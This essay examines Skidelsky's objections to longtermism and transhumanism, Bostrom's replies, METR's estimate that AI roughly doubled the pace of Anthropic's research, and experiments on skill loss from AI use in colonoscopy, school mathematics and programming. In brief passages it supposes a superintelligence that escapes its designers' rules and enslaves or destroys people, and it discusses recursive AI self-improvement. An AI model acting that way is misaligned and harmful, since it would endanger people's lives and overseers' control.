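Skidelsky complained mainly that utilitarians let the end justify the means and so rule nothing out in advance. This is true of the simplest utilitarianism, but not of the people he named. MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) against doing harm because a calculation promises good results, and Ord told readers of *The Precipice* (2020) never to abandon integrity because the stakes are high. The arithmetic is still worrying. Bostrom once calculated, from a cautious figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth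 of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Anyone who takes such sums literally can justify almost any sacrifice now for a tiny change in the odds. Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading donor to effective altruist causes, was a better warning than any example in the lecture. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, although his motives remain in dispute.

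Skidelsky also said that nobody can predict the distant effects of an action, and that transhumanists assume a "perfect Bayesian calculator" who can attach the right probability to everything. Longtermists know about this problem, and it is one reason many of them concentrate on extinction, which has one unusually clear long-run effect, that there will be no more people. The objection is much stronger against plans to steer the values or institutions of people living thousands of years from now. It also counts against Skidelsky, who was confident about what merging with machines would do to human culture.

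His third objection was that designers would have to give a superintelligence rules before it took over, but people disagree about morality, so there is no agreed code to install. "Why should super-intelligent AIs be effective altruists?" he asked. Yet people who disagree about most of ethics can still agree that a machine should not kill them. The harder problem may be getting a machine to follow even that rule reliably, and Skidelsky said little about it.

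Bostrom and Ord already agreed with Skidelsky that nobody can guarantee the machine's benevolence. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. They disagreed with Skidelsky about what to do. He accused them of being too entranced by their dream to propose shutting AI down, and quoted Ord's statement that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be a catastrophe in itself. But a permanent freeze on all technology is very different from a long delay before superintelligence, and Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe and then reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible. Skidelsky's own proposal was no firmer, since he ended the lecture by asking whether governments could stop some lines of research by not funding them, and left the question open.

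### Imperfection and Bostrom's reply

Skidelsky objected to the goal itself, so even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would not have satisfied him. He had already argued in *The Machine Age* that people make culture out of their failings, and that "a culture of robots is a contradiction in terms." At Bard he gave this argument a religious basis. He preferred the older view that evil is part of the challenge God has set for humanity, and that removing everything low and evil would spoil the harmony of the whole. Four days later, *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (Skidelsky, 2024) applied the argument to merging with machines. He said that the more computer-like people become, the nearer they come to perfect health and immortality, but that it is an open question in what sense they will still be human.

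The argument is most persuasive about death, since much of what people value in love, ambition and art seems to depend on having limited time. The argument is weak on disease and cruelty. People have written fine books about tuberculosis, but nobody would keep the disease for the sake of the books. The religious version gives believers a reason to accept evils they cannot remove, but it does not show that they should tolerate evils they can remove. Skidelsky seemed aware of the difficulty. He suggested confining science to clear benefits such as medical advances, which is where transhumanists start, but immediately admitted that no benefit is unmixed.

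*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answered this kind of argument eighteen years before *The Machine Age*. Bostrom was responding to the bioethicist Leon Kass and others who feared that enhancement would degrade people. Kass asked for respect for the special gift of human nature. Bostrom replied that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned", and listed cancer, malaria and dementia, along with the human tendencies to murder, torture and racism. He pointed out that modern people's long lives, telephones and knowledge of the stars might already make them seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their dignity.

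Bostrom separated two meanings of "dignity". It can be a moral status that entitles someone to basic respect, or an excellence that some people have more of than others. He saw no reason why a posthuman should lack either. He thought societies could extend moral status to new beings without taking it from anyone, as they had done for women and people without property.

Bostrom also answered the use of *Brave New World*, Skidelsky's model for spiritual extinction, against transhumanism. The rulers in Huxley's novel deliberately stunt their citizens' minds and train them not to want independence, which Bostrom called the exact opposite of what transhumanists propose. He is right about the novel, which is a warning about who controls the technology. Bostrom's remedy was to let individuals decide which enhancements to use.

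Individual choice is the weak point in Bostrom's case. A worker whose rivals have a chip that doubles their speed can refuse one, but he will lose his job. Skidelsky asked what sort of place people would have in a machine culture if they could keep it only by constantly upgrading themselves, and Bostrom's paper does not really deal with that pressure. It also does not deal with dependence. Someone who relies on an implant for his memory needs the company that made it to stay in business and keep supporting the model, and his own memory may weaken from disuse. Neuralink's first patient has a chip that restores an ability he had lost, which is much easier to defend than a healthy person giving up an ability he still has.

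Bostrom and Skidelsky ultimately disagree about what has value. Bostrom thinks a being's dignity depends on what it is and could become, regardless of its origin, so it would not matter greatly if our descendants were no longer human. Skidelsky valued humanness itself. Bostrom's argument is stronger on particular defects, since Skidelsky never explained which imperfections people need. But even if a posthuman could be admirable, it does not follow that anyone living now should want to become one.

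### Could such a machine exist?

In *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky appeared to say that superintelligence was impossible, which would make all this matter less. The reviewer in The Spectator Australia quoted his sentence "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being" and replied that science had not shown this, because the only science of true AI was the one its builders were then writing. The reviewer was right, since no known result in physics or computer science rules out a machine that outperforms people at every mental task.

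Skidelsky did not hold to the claim. Seven months before the book came out, he wrote in *FrankenTech* that the singularity was "almost upon us". In the book's glossary, he described superintelligence as "as yet only in contemplation" and warned that it might enslave or destroy people if anyone achieved it. In his Brompton Oratory lecture of June 2024, he said it "cannot be in doubt" that the singularity would come sooner or later, and called superintelligence "even more fanciful". He may have been giving the view of materialists there, who think the mind is just a complicated brain, since he had rejected materialism earlier in the lecture.

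He also kept changing his definition of the singularity. In 2023 it was AI exceeding human intelligence, at the Oratory it was machines becoming self-aware, and at Bard it was machines surpassing people in everything. He could consistently have said, and may have believed, that a machine will never have a mind but may still outdo people at every task. But that view does not reduce the danger. Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance, and a machine does not need to be conscious to design a better machine.

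METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on that last step. It examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks on the work, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Its team studied internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates that previous pace to March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one instead of twice.

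The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

An intelligence explosion would take more than a doubled pace. Each improvement would have to make the next one come faster, with people doing less and less of the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation may well fail, but evaluators now try to measure the step that Skidelsky treated as part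 of a descent into madness.

Skidelsky returned to artificial general intelligence in 2025. At Bard, though, he told his audience to worry less about conscious machines than about the AI that people already had or knew how to make. He quoted the editor Nathan Gardels's summary of the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that the more daily use of digital technology trains people to think like algorithms, "the less intelligent and more artificial we ourselves become". Skidelsky offered no evidence for this claim, but experiments can test it, unlike the extinction of humanness.

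## Skidelsky's last statements and the experiments on skill loss, 2025 to 2026

On 12 July 2025, Skidelsky's (2025) *Humans and Machines* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for the movement he had attacked in his Bard lecture eight months earlier. It drew on several recent talks about the ideas in *The Machine Age*. He ended by calling himself a *neo-Luddite*, meaning someone who thinks further technological innovation now threatens more than it offers.

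Skidelsky wrote mostly about jobs, health, social life and war, and barely mentioned skill. He came closest when he referred to the atrophied people in *WALL-E*, a 2008 Pixar film in which humans live on a spaceship and machines do everything for them.

### The neo-Luddite's programme

Although a Luddite, Skidelsky credited machinery with making Britain's growth in population and income possible. By his figures, the population had grown from 25 million to 70 million since 1820, and real income per head from £1,500 at most to about £30,000. Machinery made this growth possible only because people who lost their jobs could move to work that nobody had automated yet. He thought artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any job a person can, would end that, because it could take the new jobs as well as the old ones.

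He therefore wanted to slow the destruction of jobs, pay replacement incomes to people whose jobs shrink, and raise the money through "swingeing wealth taxes". He wanted to slow job losses as well as replace incomes because he believed that people get their identity from their jobs and suffer when they lose them, even with compensation. He did not say how a government would slow job losses or how high the taxes should be. He had been more specific in 2019, when he proposed a job guarantee and a 35-hour week in the public sector.

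His last book, *Keynes for Our Times*, which Yale University Press published after his death, apparently did not fill the gap. Crocker (2026), who reviewed the book for the Society of Professional Economists, reports that it suggests public investment, a job guarantee and wealth taxation, but he found the arguments thin. Skidelsky now called the 15-hour week, in which he had once placed his hopes, a "failed utopia".

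Military AI frightened Skidelsky most. In the 2025 text he noted that AI researchers such as Stuart Russell had called for pauses, and he hoped a pause might lead to a global agreement to ban or slow the most dangerous research. But he expected governments to abandon all such limits on weapons, because each would want better AI than its enemies. Treaties had limited poison gas and nuclear weapons with some success because inspectors could identify them, whereas AI was spreading into drones, surveillance, hacking and command systems at once. As Britain and Europe rearmed, he thought, defence and intelligence funding would increasingly determine what kind of AI people got. Civilians had often benefited from military inventions, but he feared that this time no civilians would be left.

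Some of Skidelsky's history was imprecise. DARPA, the American defence research agency that he named as one birthplace of the computer, dates from 1958, more than a decade after the first electronic computers. It built its ARPANET network mainly so that researchers could share computers, whereas he said it was for military intelligence. His point about inspection is stronger, although the data centres that train the largest models are big enough for inspectors to find. None of this depends on people losing skills. Skidelsky could have linked the danger to mindlessness through the example of an officer who approves a machine's targets without checking them, but he did not.

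### Diminishing returns

Skidelsky wrote that innovation had reached the point of "diminishing returns", meaning that new technology now adds only small increments to human life, and that the threat of destruction outweighs them. To show that the increments were small, he mainly asked how many of the improvements of the last fifty years people could readily imagine doing without. People who are alive because of HIV drugs or an MRI scan probably could not readily imagine doing without them. He also discussed an AI system that predicts the onset of 1,000 diseases, and said that the quality of life matters more than the number of years, though a patient who avoids a stroke gains in both.

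If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI progress is getting faster. But Skidelsky was asking what new technology adds to people's lives, and a better model may add little.

Skidelsky's last article gives another reason to doubt the claim. In June 2026, two months after his death, the International Monetary Fund's magazine published a piece drawn from the book. In *Keynes for Our Times*, Skidelsky (2026) began by contrasting AI's confident but often wrong statements with Keynes's respect for uncertainty. He quoted Keynes's list of things whose probability nobody has a scientific basis for calculating, including the price of copper in twenty years and "the obsolescence of a new invention". If Keynes was right, nobody can know that innovation will bring little further benefit. Skidelsky could have replied that deep uncertainty is a reason to go slowly, which would have been a better argument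 for neo-Luddism than diminishing returns.

The article also returns to Keynes's view that economic activity is a means to a good life and should not go beyond what such a life needs. Skidelsky thought this view could guide the discussion of AI, but did not say how.

### Skill atrophy in experts

A month after the neo-Luddite text appeared, a medical journal published what its authors believed was the first study of how regular use of AI affects doctors' results when they work without it. Colonoscopy suits the question because hospitals already record the share of each doctor's examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share is called the adenoma detection rate.

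Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had about 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If AI caused the whole fall, they were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

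There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the time with patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors saw a different mix of patients and may have hurried. Nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the patients probably remain.

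Two of the study's less prominent results add to the doubt. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. The gap could be chance, but it could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in unaided detection was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men. Some of the women's drop could have happened without AI, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

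Even if AI was responsible, three months is a short time for a skill built up over 28 years to erode. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a lapse of attention, from which a doctor could recover quickly, whereas skill atrophy should last after the AI is taken away.

A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is quicker to measure than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory result. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp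 in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. AI did not help them or leave them measurably worse. The trial cannot rule out a small loss, but for these doctors its margin of error excludes a decline as steep as the Polish study's central estimate.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital that gives up AI, but not one that uses it every day and loses it for an afternoon, which is closer to the dependence Skidelsky feared. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on the question, the Polish one. Lasting skill loss in experts is still unproven. The flat result for experienced doctors supports Skidelsky's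 point about diminishing returns better than anything he cited.

### Failure to learn in novices

Novices face a different danger, because they may never acquire the skill, a problem The Next Web's *Never-skilling* names in its title. The evidence on novices is better than the evidence on experts because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It involved nearly a thousand Turkish students in grades 9 to 11, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. After a lesson from their teacher, some students practised without AI. Others used "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group used "GPT Tutor", which was instructed to help students find the answer without giving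 it away. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In a later exam without help, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students, as the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports. The guarded tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. The GPT Base students had used it as a "crutch", and Bastani and colleagues found that they did not realise they had learned less.

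Adults at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, though it is closer to 15% of the marks. The gap was widest on debugging, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all of them finished, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

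Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were novices only with Trio, so the result applies to experienced people whenever they have to learn something new. The study was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows what either group remembered a month later. The assistant, GPT-4o, responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted.

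Some studies find no harm or even a gain. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Without the AI afterwards, the rate was 36.3%, which was no real change from the first phase after adjusting for differences between patients. These doctors had not lost skill, but they had not clearly gained any over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it cannot show whether they would otherwise have improved. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who started with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

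### How people use the tool

GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, so the model alone cannot explain why only GPT Base did harm. Shen and Tamkin found differences just as large among people using the same assistant. They watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups by how they used it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
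|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

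The people who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who asked only about concepts took barely longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But the groups were tiny. The participants also chose their own methods, so those who asked why the code worked may have been better learners to begin with.

Larger and newer studies have the same difficulty. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice records looked more AI-like improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had also made the rosters for two elite programming contests. Elite programmers may use AI to extend their practice while others use it to avoid practising, or the contests may select people who learn well anyway. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How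 AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants could request AI help only in the middle phase. They asked for it more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. The study links the loss to help that replaced their own reasoning.

This evidence counts against Skidelsky's claim that every encroachment of robots makes people less human, at least where skill is concerned. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, suggests that the benefit may depend less on the model than on the teaching around it, which schools can change.

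Skidelsky could have answered that people rarely choose the careful design. In *The Machine Age* he criticized a way of thinking that puts efficiency before purpose, and the experiments give him some support. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as possible, as many employers do. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. A student who wants to finish her homework will likewise prefer the version that gives her the answer. But if deadlines and defaults cause the loss of skill, the remedy is to change them, and slowing innovation in general would not do that.

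No one knows how much skill loss is happening outside experiments. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI often improves immediate performance while leaving people's unaided ability flat or reduced, depending on the design, but does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies can measure learning in small groups. Usage records cover far more people, but they show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it.

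### What no experiment can test

An exam can show that students learned less algebra, but not whether algebra still matters when a machine does it better. Skidelsky needed to judge whether a skill still matters, because losing some skills, such as invisible mending, is no great loss. None of these studies measured general intelligence, so they do not confirm the line he quoted at Bard about people becoming "less intelligent and more artificial".

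Spiritual extinction is even harder to test for, since its victims would report that they were happy. Skidelsky's claim that being human consists of imperfection is a value judgment, so a trial could not refute it. The neo-Luddite judgment that the threat of destruction now outweighs the benefits of innovation also depends partly on values, and partly on the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experiments can inform estimates of that chance, for instance by showing how military systems fail, but they cannot settle how much risk is worth taking for a longer life.
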